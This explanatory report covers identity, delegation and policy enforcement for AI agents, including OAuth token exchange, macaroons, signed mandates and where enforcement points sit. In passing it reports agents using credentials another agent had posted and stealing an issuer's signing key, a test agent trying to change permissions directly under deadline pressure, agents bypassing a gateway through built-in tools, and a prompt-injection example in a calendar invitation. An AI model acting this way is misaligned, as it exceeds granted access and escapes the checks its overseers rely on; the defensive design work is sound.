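NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. What a thief can do with one depends on the kind of token and what else the thief has.

| What the thief has | One-year bearer token | Five-minute token tied to a key |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Use from anywhere until it expires or somebody revokes it | No use, because the thief cannot sign the proof |
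| Copies of the token and the key | The same, as there is no key | Use from anywhere for up to five minutes |
| Control of the running agent | Use through the agent, and a copy to keep | Use for as long as the control lasts |

If the theft happens at a random moment and nobody notices, the bearer token works for another six months on average, and the five-minute token for another two and a half minutes, even if the thief has the key. The two-and-a-half-minute figure holds only if renewal requires more than the old key. Otherwise the thief can keep renewing the token, so the issuer should check where the instance is running at each renewal.

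When a thief uses a stolen bearer token, the logs show the requests as coming from the agent. If the token is bound to a key that the thief lacks, the requests are rejected, and the logs show which instance's token leaked, so the rejections can serve as an alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents could use the Hugging Face credentials that one of them had posted, but copies of key-bound tokens would have been useless without the keys.

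Neither token protects against someone who controls the running agent, perhaps by feeding it instructions hidden in a document. The records will correctly identify instance 17 but won't show who was directing it. The scheme also fails if someone steals the issuer's signing key, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's.

### What hardware attestation adds

An intruder who controls a machine's operating system can copy keys from its memory and deceive the SPIRE helper about which program is requesting a credential. Hardware attestation makes this harder. As the machine starts, a security chip stores a hash of each piece of software the machine loads. The chip then signs the hashes with a key that never leaves it, and the issuer compares them with the hashes of approved software before granting a credential. The chip can also hold the agent's private key, so an intruder can use the key only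 while controlling the machine.

Attestation is good evidence that approved software started on a known machine, but it doesn't show that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has exploited one since. For example, if a forged invoice contains text that the model treats as an instruction, the hashes that attestation checks stay the same. When the model runs on a vendor's servers, the company's attestation covers the harness but not the model, unless the vendor attests its servers too. The company also has to trust the chip's maker.

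Many agents also run on employees' own computers, where companies have less control over the hardware. NIST expects this to continue and recommends running such agents in a hardened harness or a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access.

### Identity shown to outsiders

A bank that receives a payment request from instance 17 cannot look up the instance in the company's registry, but the agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed could supply the information. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, uses the same term for a more limited file, in which an operator publishes an agent's address, skills and login requirements. Either kind of card is only a claim until someone the bank trusts signs it. An agent probably shouldn't show a card with Alice's name on it to every website it visits.

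Chan and co-authors developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which assigns an identifier to each instance, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other 747s. A bank could use the identifier to learn of earlier incidents involving the same type of agent, or to find whom to contact to shut one down. They think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts real people.

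Signed web requests are closer to practical use. Today, automated programs usually identify themselves to websites with a line of text that anyone can copy. With signed requests, the agent's operator publishes its public keys at a known address. The agent signs selected parts of each request and includes a pointer to the keys, and the website fetches the keys to check the signature. This proves that someone with the operator's private key sent the request. The request identifies the agent instance or the user only if the operator includes that information.

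The Web Bot Auth working group is developing the method at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet. The programme for one meeting (IETF, 2025) lists sessions on the architecture, a directory for keys and a registry. The group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) gave 40 minutes each to signed requests and anonymous bot authentication. These are in tension, because a website that wants to complain about an agent needs to know who operates it, while a user may have good reasons to avoid being tracked across the web.

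None of this helps much with an agent that someone runs privately on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. No company issues the agent an identity, and the person running it may not want it to have one. That person can sign requests with a key they generate, so that a website recognises the key next time. But anyone can easily generate a million keys, so a key does little for accountability until a bank, cloud host or other known party links it to a person. Websites can refuse or restrict unsigned requests, but they cannot conclude that an unsigned request came from a human.

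NIST notes that a business may similarly struggle to tell a consumer from their AI agent if the consumer has given the agent their password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at authenticators for agents that are linked to the user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

### The NIST project and the IETF drafts

Booth and colleagues published the concept paper on February 5, 2026, and took comments until April 2. They planned to focus on agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that the agency had received around 650 emails in response, most of them with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well. In September, NIST (2026)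 also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed the concept paper on October 27. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its ten tenets. Under these tenets, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

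The project has not yet produced the practice guide meant to show how to build such a system. In November, the programme for Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration as "planned", and the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), invited comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026, so anyone searching for the documents needs to try both terms.

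The main proposal at the IETF is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which treats agents as workloads and combines existing standards without defining new protocols. *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a blog post by the vendor SecureW2, reports that the March version called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and required exactly one workload identifier per agent. The working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but does not make it a standard.

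The standards underneath it are also unfinished. WIMSE's draft on workload credentials had reached its last call for comments, according to slides from the July IETF meeting. The minutes show that the group received a lot of feedback on tying a key to a workload's identity and planned to finish by the November meeting in San Francisco. The July meeting also included a five-minute slot on hardware attestation of workloads.

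IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Galluzzo found NIST's respondents divided, with more in favour of adapting existing standards than replacing them. The *Assembly Required* argument is convincing for agents inside one organisation, because SPIFFE, OAuth and DPoP already cover the steps from issuing a credential to revoking it. It is weaker for agents that deal with strangers, because they still lack a trusted party to vouch for them.

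### How missing identities appear in the records

Shared service accounts are the easiest failure to spot, because one account appears on several machines at once or makes more calls in a minute than one agent could. Hill adds a less visible case, in which two builds of an agent use the same account and nothing in the log distinguishes the faulty build from the sound one. The shared account may also have far more permissions than the task requires. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article, describes a test agent that was supposed to file access requests. After a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner, the agent tried to change the permissions directly. With a shared administrator account, such an attempt would appear in the log as a legitimate change by an administrator, without the name of the person who wanted it.

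When agents borrow a user's token, the records can show the user doing implausible things. For example, Alice might seem to make forty payments in a minute, or to work from a data centre while she is on holiday. An agent that runs on her laptop during office hours leaves no such signs. Agents can also acquire a user's credentials partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, allows requests for more input from the user. NIST warns that such requests could be used to ask for a password, and the protocol's documentation warns against using them for sensitive information. A login in Alice's name from a new machine shortly after such a request would be worth investigating.

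Investigators cannot search for an unregistered agent by name, so they have to look for unexplained activity. A computer with no registered agent may be sending traffic to a model vendor, or the vendor's bill may exceed what the registered agents used. Neither sign appears when an agent uses a model running on an employee's own machine. That agent may become visible only when it presents a credential that is missing from the registry.

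When sub-agents have no identities of their own, their actions appear to be their parent's. A single instance then seems to work on two unrelated tasks at once, or a service's log contains calls that are missing from the instance's own transcript. Hill recommends recording each sub-agent, its parent and the prompt the parent gave it, because a malicious instruction from a poisoned document may be visible only in that prompt. In Alice's case, if the payment agent had used the assistant's credential, the decision record would name instance 4 of the assistant, even though that instance never contacted the payment service.

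## Recording on whose authority an agent acts

A separate credential for each agent instance identifies the agent behind a payment, but not the person the agent was acting for. Suppose Bob, who works in marketing and is not allowed to make payments, asks the assistant to settle an invoice from an events company. The assistant passes the job to payment agent instance 17, which presents a genuine credential. The payment service accepts the request because payment agents are allowed to make payments. The log correctly identifies the agent as instance 17, but an investigator cannot distinguish Bob's payment from one that Alice requested.

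### The confused deputy

Programmers ran into this problem long before they had AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in the same directory as its billing file. It let the compiler write to any file in that directory so that the compiler could save usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

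The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources.

Hardy argues for capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file. The user would have had none for the billing file, so the compiler could not have overwritten it on the user's behalf.

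Bob's payment has the same structure. If the payment agent could pay only with a capability from the person making the request, Bob's job would fail, because he has none to give. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this rule at every step from the user to the service. They also think the problem is harder for agents than it was for the compiler, because a model's decisions are probabilistic, several parties each hold part of the authority, and a document the agent reads can contain a misleading request.

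### The principal hierarchy and the attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues number their layers of principals from 0 to 4 to keep track of the sources of authority. Alice's payment involves all five layers.

| Layer | Kind of principal | In Alice's payment | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | Alice | Requests the task and delegates her authority |
| 1 | Operator | Alice's company | Chooses the agents and tools, and sets policy |
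| 2 | Planning agent | Assistant, instance 4 | Breaks the task into jobs |
| 3 | Sub-agent | Payment agent, instance 17 | Requests the payment |
| 4 | Service | Payment service | Carries it out |

In this hierarchy, legitimate authority starts at layer 0. Every later action should be traceable to something a person delegated and stay within it, and that person should be able to challenge the action afterwards. The layers describe only authority. Information takes other routes. For example, a supplier's email can influence which invoice the assistant pays, although the supplier has no authority over the payment. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tracking delegation and the origin of information separately, then considering both when an agent calls a tool.

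They use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. This can happen when an agent doesn't pass on context. If the assistant tells the payment agent only to "pay invoice 8841", the request reaches the payment service without Bob's name. Investigators may also be unable to match the records of several agents that ran at once under different organisations, or may find that one company has already deleted its logs.

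### Impersonation and delegation

An agent could avoid losing Alice's name by presenting a token that identifies her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways of doing this.

With impersonation, the agent's token identifies only Alice, so the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from her within the rights the token grants. The issuer can still limit the token to certain operations, a short period or a single use. Older services can accept such a token without changes, but their logs will record the agent's actions as Alice's. The issuer's records might show that an agent requested the token, if someone can match them to the payment.

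With delegation, the token the service receives identifies both Alice and the agent acting on her behalf. A record built from that token can show which agent acted and for whom. Delegation is almost always the better choice for agents, because impersonation leaves out the agent's identity, which the company may need later and cannot recover from the payment service.

### Token exchange in Alice's case

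Token exchange works through an authorization server, the part of OAuth that issues tokens. An agent trades a token it has received for one it can use at the next service. For Alice's payment, the exchanges could go like this:

1. Alice signs in and receives a token. Its `may_act` field identifies assistant instance 4 as an agent that may act for her.
2. The assistant sends the authorization server two tokens. The "subject token" is Alice's, and the "actor token" proves the assistant's own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token with Alice as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
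3. The assistant sends the job and the new token to payment agent instance 17. The payment agent makes its own exchange, using the token it received as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token.
4. The payment agent presents the resulting token to the payment service.

Without the expiry time and a few other fields, the final token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
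  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent/17",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant/4"
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token, and the first `sub` identifies the person the agent acts for, here Alice. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous one. To get the delegation chain in order, an investigator starts with Alice and then reads the actors from the innermost `act` outward.

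If an agent sends only a subject token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when it sends both tokens, the server may issue one that identifies Alice alone, so a company should check whether its tokens contain a chain. The server should also require agents to authenticate before an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

Agents can also easily request more rights than they need. An agent that lists several operations and several services in one request is asking for every operation at every service. For example, a request for "read" and "write" at both the document store and the payment service covers four rights. If the agent only needs to read documents and write payments, it can make two separate requests that cover just those two rights.

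### What a service may do with the earlier actors

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". In the example, the payment service may base its decision on Alice, the scope and payment agent 17, but not on the assistant.

Suppose the company finds a fault in assistant instance 4 and configures the payment service to refuse any payment with that instance in its chain. This breaks the standard and is unreliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for building, preserving or checking a chain across several exchanges. If an authorization server leaves out the earlier actors, the payment service accepts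 the payment because the assistant isn't in the chain. The company would do better to stop the authorization server from issuing tokens to the faulty instance and to revoke those it has already issued.

Investigators can still use the nested fields, but only as far as they trust the issuer. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft extension, notes that a service without separately signed evidence of earlier steps relies on the current issuer to have preserved the chain accurately. The signature proves that the issuer put the assistant in the token, but it doesn't prove that the assistant took part.

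Prasad and colleagues propose six standard formats for recording the chain of actors that handled a request. In the three "declared" formats, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the three "verified" formats, each actor also signs evidence of its own step, which investigators can check later. Each group offers a choice of revealing the whole chain, a selected part or only the current actor. A service outside the company might not need the names of every internal agent, but if its policy depends on who handled the request earlier, it needs a format that identifies those earlier actors.

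The June 2026 version of the proposal was still a work in progress. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a simpler gap. Existing standards do not consistently represent delegated actors across token types or classify what kind of entity an actor is. In the token above, only the company's naming convention indicates that `payment-agent/17` is an AI agent and not a person or an ordinary program.

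### Calculating the effective permissions

Alice may pay up to 5,000 euros. The assistant may pay up to 10,000, because it also works for a finance director who has that limit, and the payment agent may pay up to 2,000. A payment on Alice's behalf has to satisfy every limit in the chain:

```
effective limit = min(5,000, 10,000, 2,000) = 2,000 euros
```

For permissions that are not numbers, the calculation keeps only those that all the principals share. If Alice may pay suppliers and expenses but the payment agent may pay only suppliers, the agent may pay only suppliers when acting for her. *SARC* calls this "authority intersection" and includes it to stop agents from gaining authority as they pass work to each other.

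A service that checks only one of the limits can make mistakes that an ordinary payment doesn't reveal:

| Limit the service checks | 1,800 euros | 3,500 euros | 7,500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only the assistant's (10,000) | Allow | Allow, wrongly | Allow, wrongly |
| Only Alice's (5,000) | Allow | Allow, wrongly | Refuse |
| Only the payment agent's (2,000) | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

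If the service checks only the assistant's limit, anyone who can give the assistant a job can spend up to 10,000 euros. Alice can then spend twice her own limit by asking an agent to pay, and Bob, who has no authority to spend, can also spend 10,000. Checking only the payment agent's limit gives the right results for Alice, but not for a colleague who may spend only 500 euros. The company should therefore test payments for people with different limits, including people with none.

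The rule about earlier actors affects where to do this calculation. If the assistant's limit were 1,000 euros instead of 10,000, the right answer would be 1,000. But a payment service that follows the standard and looks up the limits itself would arrive at 2,000, because it may use Alice's limit and the payment agent's, but not the assistant's, as the assistant is an earlier actor.

The authorization server can solve this by applying the limits at each exchange. With the original numbers, it calculates min(5,000, 10,000) = 5,000 when the assistant requests a token, then min(5,000, 2,000) = 2,000 when the payment agent does. It puts the result in a top-level field, which the payment service may use. Ordinary OAuth scopes such as `payments.create` cannot express an amount, but Surapani and colleagues point to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that adds structured transaction details.

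A person's approval of a payment shouldn't extend the agent's delegated authority. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) combines that authority with rules from the agent's owner and from the site it uses, and applies the strictest verdict. A required review can hold back a payment that the delegation allows, but it cannot authorise one that the delegation forbids. If Alice approves a payment of 3,500 euros, which is over the payment agent's limit, the agent still cannot make it until someone with the right to raise the limit does so.

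Taking the minimum does not always work. In Hardy's case, the compiler legitimately needed to write to a statistics file that users could not change, and limiting it to the permissions it shared with the user would have prevented this. A payment agent may similarly need to update a register that Alice cannot edit. The company should treat that update as a separate action on its own authority and record it with a separate chain. Otherwise, the company may be tempted to give the agent one broad set of permissions for both jobs, which is how Tymshare lost its billing records.

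### Credentials that holders can narrow but not widen

Asking an authorization server for a narrower token at every step is slow if an agent starts many sub-agents. Macaroons are tokens that let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Surapani and colleagues describe these restrictions, called caveats, as limits on who may use the token and how, where and when they may use it.

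Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Only someone with the key can calculate the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the payment service holds a secret key K. It issues a macaroon for Alice's task, and the assistant narrows it before passing it on:

```
code 0 = HMAC(K, "task 8841")
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "amount up to 5,000 EUR")
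code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "amount up to 2,000 EUR")
```

HMAC is a common keyed hash. The service creates code 0 and code 1, but gives the assistant only code 1. The assistant uses code 1 as the key for code 2, then sends the payment agent code 2 with the text of the task and both caveats. When the payment agent presents these, the service recalculates all three codes from K and checks that the last code matches the one it received and that the payment satisfies every caveat.

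The payment agent cannot remove the 2,000-euro limit, because it would need code 1, which it has never had. It could add a caveat of "up to 50,000 EUR", but the other two caveats would still apply. The assistant does have code 1, so it can still spend up to 5,000 euros itself. Narrowing a copy for a sub-agent doesn't reduce the rights of the agent that passed it on.

A basic macaroon is weak for attribution because it doesn't prove who added a caveat. The token shows that someone limited the payment to 2,000 euros, but not that the assistant did. Checking the token also requires the secret key, so other services cannot check it unless they share the key.

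Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, which a service can check offline. They contain rules in a small logic language, and a holder can add blocks that narrow the permissions but cannot widen them. Surapani and colleagues also describe invocation-bound capability tokens, which combine the agent's identity, its narrowed authority and evidence of each step in one chain. They rate these tokens as between a concept and a prototype, while macaroons are in operational use, though not across whole agent systems.

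All of these designs require the service to interpret the restrictions. "Amount up to 2,000 EUR" is easy to check, but "only what is needed to settle the approved invoices" is not. A service should refuse a token with a restriction it cannot interpret, because ignoring the restriction would give the agent more permissions than the token allows. Companies that use different names for the same permission will also struggle to verify that one agent's rights are narrower than another's.

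### Attribution tuples and signed mandates

Two preprints from 2026 show what a company could record alongside these credentials. The attribution tuple has a fixed set of fields for the answers to *SARC*'s questions about an action. For Alice's payment, the fields would list Alice as the requester, assistant instance 4 as the planner, payment agent instance 17 as the executor, the function that creates payments, the authority Alice delegated, and the limit of 2,000 euros. The nested actors in an OAuth token show the order of the agents, and the tuple adds their roles. *SARC* links the records of related actions into a tree.

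In *SARC*, Besanson evaluated the framework on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. The framework executed no actions that broke a hard limit, provided the rules described the limits exactly. It also reduced overspending against softer limits by 89.5% compared with a system that had only machine-readable policies. Besanson attributes this reduction to the built-in response of slowing the agent down, not to any special advantage of *SARC*. Neither result measures whether an investigator could use the tuples to attribute an action correctly.

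Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, starts with the authorisation itself. A mandate is a signed document, modelled on the civil-law contract in which one person acts in the name of another. It identifies the principal and the agent, and lists the tools the agent may call, the permitted values, the conditions, the period of validity and any right to delegate further. An invented pair for Alice's task might read:

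```
mandate      M-204                     M-204-1
signed by    Alice                     assistant, instance 4
agent        assistant, instance 4     payment agent, instance 17
may do       pay suppliers on file     pay suppliers on file
amount       up to 5,000 EUR           up to 2,000 EUR
valid        today, 09:00-17:00        today, 14:00-14:30
oversight    automatic                 automatic
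delegation   one further agent         none
```

Every tool call must pass through a proxy, which checks both signatures and confirms that the mandate the assistant gave the payment agent is no broader than the one Alice gave the assistant. The assistant may add conditions but not remove them, and it may not make a payment automatic if it requires human confirmation. The proxy decides without using an AI model, and it refuses the call if anything is missing or has expired.

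However, Racioppi's decision rule does not compare Alice's mandate with her spending limit. If she signed a mandate for 50,000 euros, it could exceed her limit even though the signatures and the narrowing were all valid. The company would need to check her limit when she signs, or issue her a mandate of its own so that the chain starts with the company.

Racioppi describes *Mandato* as a system under construction and provides a measurement plan but no results. One target is for the proxy to add no more than 5% of a tool's median run time in 95% of automatic decisions. Another is for every call that reaches a tool to have a log record, even after the proxy restarts or the decision service fails. The legal claim is also untested, since no court has settled whether signing a mandate for an AI agent counts as a legal act of delegation.

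### When the work branches

The assistant may split the invoices among payment agents 17, 18 and 19. Each agent's token shows a path from Alice through the assistant, but not the other two branches. Prasad and colleagues therefore give the whole workflow one identifier that appears in all its tokens. An investigator can use it to collect the branches, but the draft has no rules for finding them or for combining them when they rejoin.

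Narrowing can also fail when delegation branches. Suppose Alice's 5,000 euros were a daily total instead of a limit on each payment. The assistant could give each of the three agents a budget of 2,000 euros, which is below her limit, yet together they could spend 6,000. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design problem. One solution is to divide the budget so that the parts add up to no more than 5,000, but this can leave one agent with unused money while another runs out. The alternative is a central counter that every payment updates before it goes ahead. This lets the agents use the whole budget, but payments have to stop when the counter is unavailable.

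Branches can merge too. If Alice and the finance director both ask the assistant to pay invoices, it might combine them into one job for a payment agent. Giving that job the director's limit would let Alice's invoices exceed her authority, while giving it Alice's limit could block payments the director is allowed to make. Keeping each payment tied to the person who requested it is simpler, even when one agent handles them all.

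### Withdrawing authority during a task

Suppose the company suspends Alice's right to make payments at 14:01, when instance 17 already has a token that expires at 14:07. Cancelling Alice's original token may not stop the 14:02 payment, because under RFC 8693 an exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An authorization server can pass on the cancellation to the new token, but the standard does not require it to.

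The company could also cancel every active token with the same workflow identifier, provided the payment service checks for cancellations. *Mandato* sends signed revocations to the proxy, which refuses all calls if its revocation list is older than a set limit. A limit of 30 seconds would catch the suspension before 14:02, but it would also stop every agent behind the proxy whenever the list is unavailable for more than 30 seconds.

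A token can also remain valid after the task it was for is finished. If the assistant has settled the last approved invoice by 14:03, the payment agent has no reason to pay anyone else, but its token stays valid for another four minutes. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting the number of uses and tying tokens to the state of the task. They consider it an unsolved problem to withdraw authority from everything downstream, including sub-agents, stored data and calls waiting to run. Asking users to reauthorise every few minutes doesn't solve the problem, because they tire of the requests and grant broad permissions to stop them.

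Records should include the time of each authorisation decision and revocation, so that investigators can tell whether a payment was authorised when it was made. Later decisions should not alter these records. If a principal approves an action after it has run, *Mandato* adds a signed record of the approval and leaves the original entry in place.

### Scheduled agents

Many agents run when nobody is present. If Alice schedules a payment run for every Sunday at 2 a.m., her session will have ended by the time it starts. For such cases, RFC 8693 allows the server to issue a refresh token, a credential that lets the agent obtain new access tokens after the original one has expired. The agent can then run without Alice, but it may still be making payments in her name months after she has moved to another department.

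Kaul and colleagues propose a "standing delegation" for recurring work. The agent's authority continues from one run to the next, but it remains limited and revocable, and the system keeps refreshing the policies that apply. A company can do the same with ordinary tokens by recalculating the agent's effective permissions before every run. If Alice's limit fell from 5,000 to 1,000 euros in March, the payment agent should be able to pay only 1,000 for her in April, even if her limit was higher when she created the schedule. If she has left the company, the run should wait until someone else takes responsibility for it.

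Alternatively, the company can make a role such as "head of accounts" the principal, which *Mandato* permits. The schedule then stays valid when staff change, but the company has to keep a dated list of who held the role so that the delegation chain can be traced to a person.

In either case, the record for a Sunday payment should not suggest that Alice requested it that night. It should identify the standing authorisation, the person who created it and when, the most recent renewal, and the scheduler that started the run:

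```
chain        Alice (accounts), standing authorisation S-31
             > scheduler
             > payment agent, instance 52
created      12 January, by Alice
renewed      1 April, by Alice
run started  5 April, 02:00, by schedule
```

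## Checking policy before each action and recording the decision

The enforcement point has to check every tool call against the signed delegation chain and the company's policy. The chain cannot stop a payment by itself, and a confused or hijacked agent could make an unauthorized payment through any route that skips the check.

### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this rule "complete mediation". It requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A company breaks the rule if it checks every daytime payment but lets a repair script call the payment service directly at night. The rule also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so meeting it depends on the identity and delegation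 work.

Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that store the result of a check to save time, because somebody then has to update every stored result when authority changes. They also advised refusing anything that no rule permits, because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually blocks legitimate work and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets something through and may go unnoticed.

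"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) considers relying on records alone, an approach called "compromise recording". Its example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can still get the contents but the damage will show. According to the paper, computer systems rarely used this approach because a break-in usually does no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the traces.

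### One payment from request to outcome

With an enforcement point in place, Alice's payment goes through seven steps.

1. The model in payment agent instance 17 proposes a tool call to pay 1,800 euros to supplier-311, and the harness sends the request to the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point checks the agent's credential and delegation chain, calculates the effective permissions, and looks up any other facts the policy uses, such as when the company added the supplier.
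3. It evaluates the policy on these inputs.
4. It reaches a verdict, which is to allow the payment, deny it or hold it for a person to review.
5. It saves the decision record. If it cannot save the record, it refuses the payment.
6. If the verdict is to allow, it sends the payment service exactly the request it checked.
7. It adds the outcome as a separate entry with the same record number.

If the record is saved before the payment and the enforcement point crashes between the two, the company is left with a record and no payment, which is easier to sort out than a payment with no record. The payment service can also refuse a second payment with the same record number, so the agent can safely retry after a timeout.

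*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies the evaluation in more detail for the Open Agent Passport, a system from APort Technologies. A "passport" is a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. The algorithm refuses a call if the passport is inactive or lacks the required capability, or if no policy covers the call. It then tests each rule and refuses the call if any rule forbids it. Only a request that passes these checks can go to a person for approval. The software that accompanied the March 2026 paper could allow and deny calls but did not yet support human review.

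Review works only if the reviewer can see what they are approving. Surapani and colleagues criticise prompts that ask only "Allow this action?" because they don't show what authority the person is delegating. They recommend displaying the operation, its details, the delegated limits and the sources that influenced the request. The reviewer should be able to approve the request once, narrow it or refuse it.

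### What the decision record contains

The table combines fields that Surapani and colleagues recommend with a few that Alice's company would need.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and time | 90417, at 14:02:06 | None directly, but it links the record to the payment service's log |
| Agent instance and type | Instance 17, type 7c1e... | Which agent acted |
| Delegation chain | Alice > assistant 4 > payment agent 17 | For whom it acted |
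| Operation and arguments | Pay 1,800 euros to supplier-311 | What it asked to do |
| Policy version, hash and matching rule | Version 12, 4d90..., rule 3 | Under which policy |
| Effective permissions and expiry | Up to 2,000 euros, until 14:07 | With which permissions |
| Stated task | Settle approved supplier invoices | For what purpose, as stated |
| Facts used and their source | Supplier added 3 February, from the supplier register | Supports the answers on policy and permissions |
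| Content that influenced the request | Invoice 8841, received by email | Gives evidence about purpose |
| Verdict, reason and any reviewer | Allow | None of the six, but it shows whether the action had approval |
| Outcome, added afterwards | Paid at 14:02:07 | What it actually did |

It is easy to leave the facts used and the policy version out of the record of a decision. Without the facts, nobody can rerun the policy later to check the verdict. Uchibeke's algorithm lists the tool call, the passport, the verdict and the reason as signed items, but not the policy. The enforcement point should also record refusals, because they show what an agent tried to do. An investigator will want assurance that nobody has altered the records since, which takes separate measures.

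### Where to put the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six possible places for the check. Most of the trade-offs are visible in three of them.

| Placement | What can bypass it | What context it has | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Calls outside the framework's normal route, or an intruder who controls the process | The task, the plan and earlier steps | Low for a local check, but a median of 53 ms for Uchibeke's, which consults a remote service |
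| At a gateway between agent and tools | Any tool the agent can reach without the gateway | The request and its token, but usually not what the agent has read | A network trip plus the check |
| At the resource, such as the payment service | Direct access to the underlying database | The operation and the current state of the resource, but often only the credential holder's name | Low to moderate |

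A check inside the agent's process is only as trustworthy as that process. Uchibeke's design assumes that the agent framework calls the check correctly every time. The same paper cites security guidance in which the chip maker NVIDIA calls such controls insufficient, because an application cannot monitor what happens after it starts another program. If an agent has permission to run a script and the script calls the payment service, the check covers the command that started the script but not the payment.

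An agent can bypass a gateway if it has other tools for the same action. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes that had a gateway installed but kept their built-in tools for running commands, reading files and using the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. An organisation can disable the built-in tools or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Keeping the services' keys at the gateway, as Kodathala's broker does, is a stronger safeguard than either.

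Policy checks add relatively little delay for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. In Kodathala's tests, a model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so a 53-millisecond check would add between about 0.4% and 5%. If a program made 300 tool calls in a row without consulting the model, the checks would add about 16 seconds. Surapani and colleagues suggest a quick check for routine calls and a full one for risky or unfamiliar calls, but warn that an attacker could then overload the system with borderline requests.

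One review uses a constructed example to show why context matters. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system grants the assistant permission to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

The enforcement point allows the calendar request and labels the returned invitations as untrusted. It blocks the assistant's salary lookup because the HR system is outside the delegated permissions and the request came from untrusted text. It also blocks the assistant's email to the outside address. Neither block requires software to recognise the text as malicious. The enforcement point records the rule that applied and the untrusted sources, and the user can then confirm the block or approve a narrower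 action.

Running the check elsewhere could change the result. A gateway in front of the email service would receive a valid token and an outside address. Unless it also received details of the delegation, it would have to block all outside email or let this message through. A check that follows the whole workflow has the information to refuse the message for the right reason, but a sub-agent might bypass it by sending email another way, and then only the email service could refuse the message. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several layers.

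The calendar case is fairly easy because summarising meetings doesn't require permission to send anything. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, the refusal would depend much more on the "untrusted" label. Keeping that label attached as a model summarises and rephrases text is still an open research problem.

### Why the verdict comes from code and not from a model

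A company could ask a second language model to judge each request. Models are good at interpreting ambiguous language, but their decisions vary. Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, and the models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them. The most expensive model refused half. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a judge wrongly allows 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

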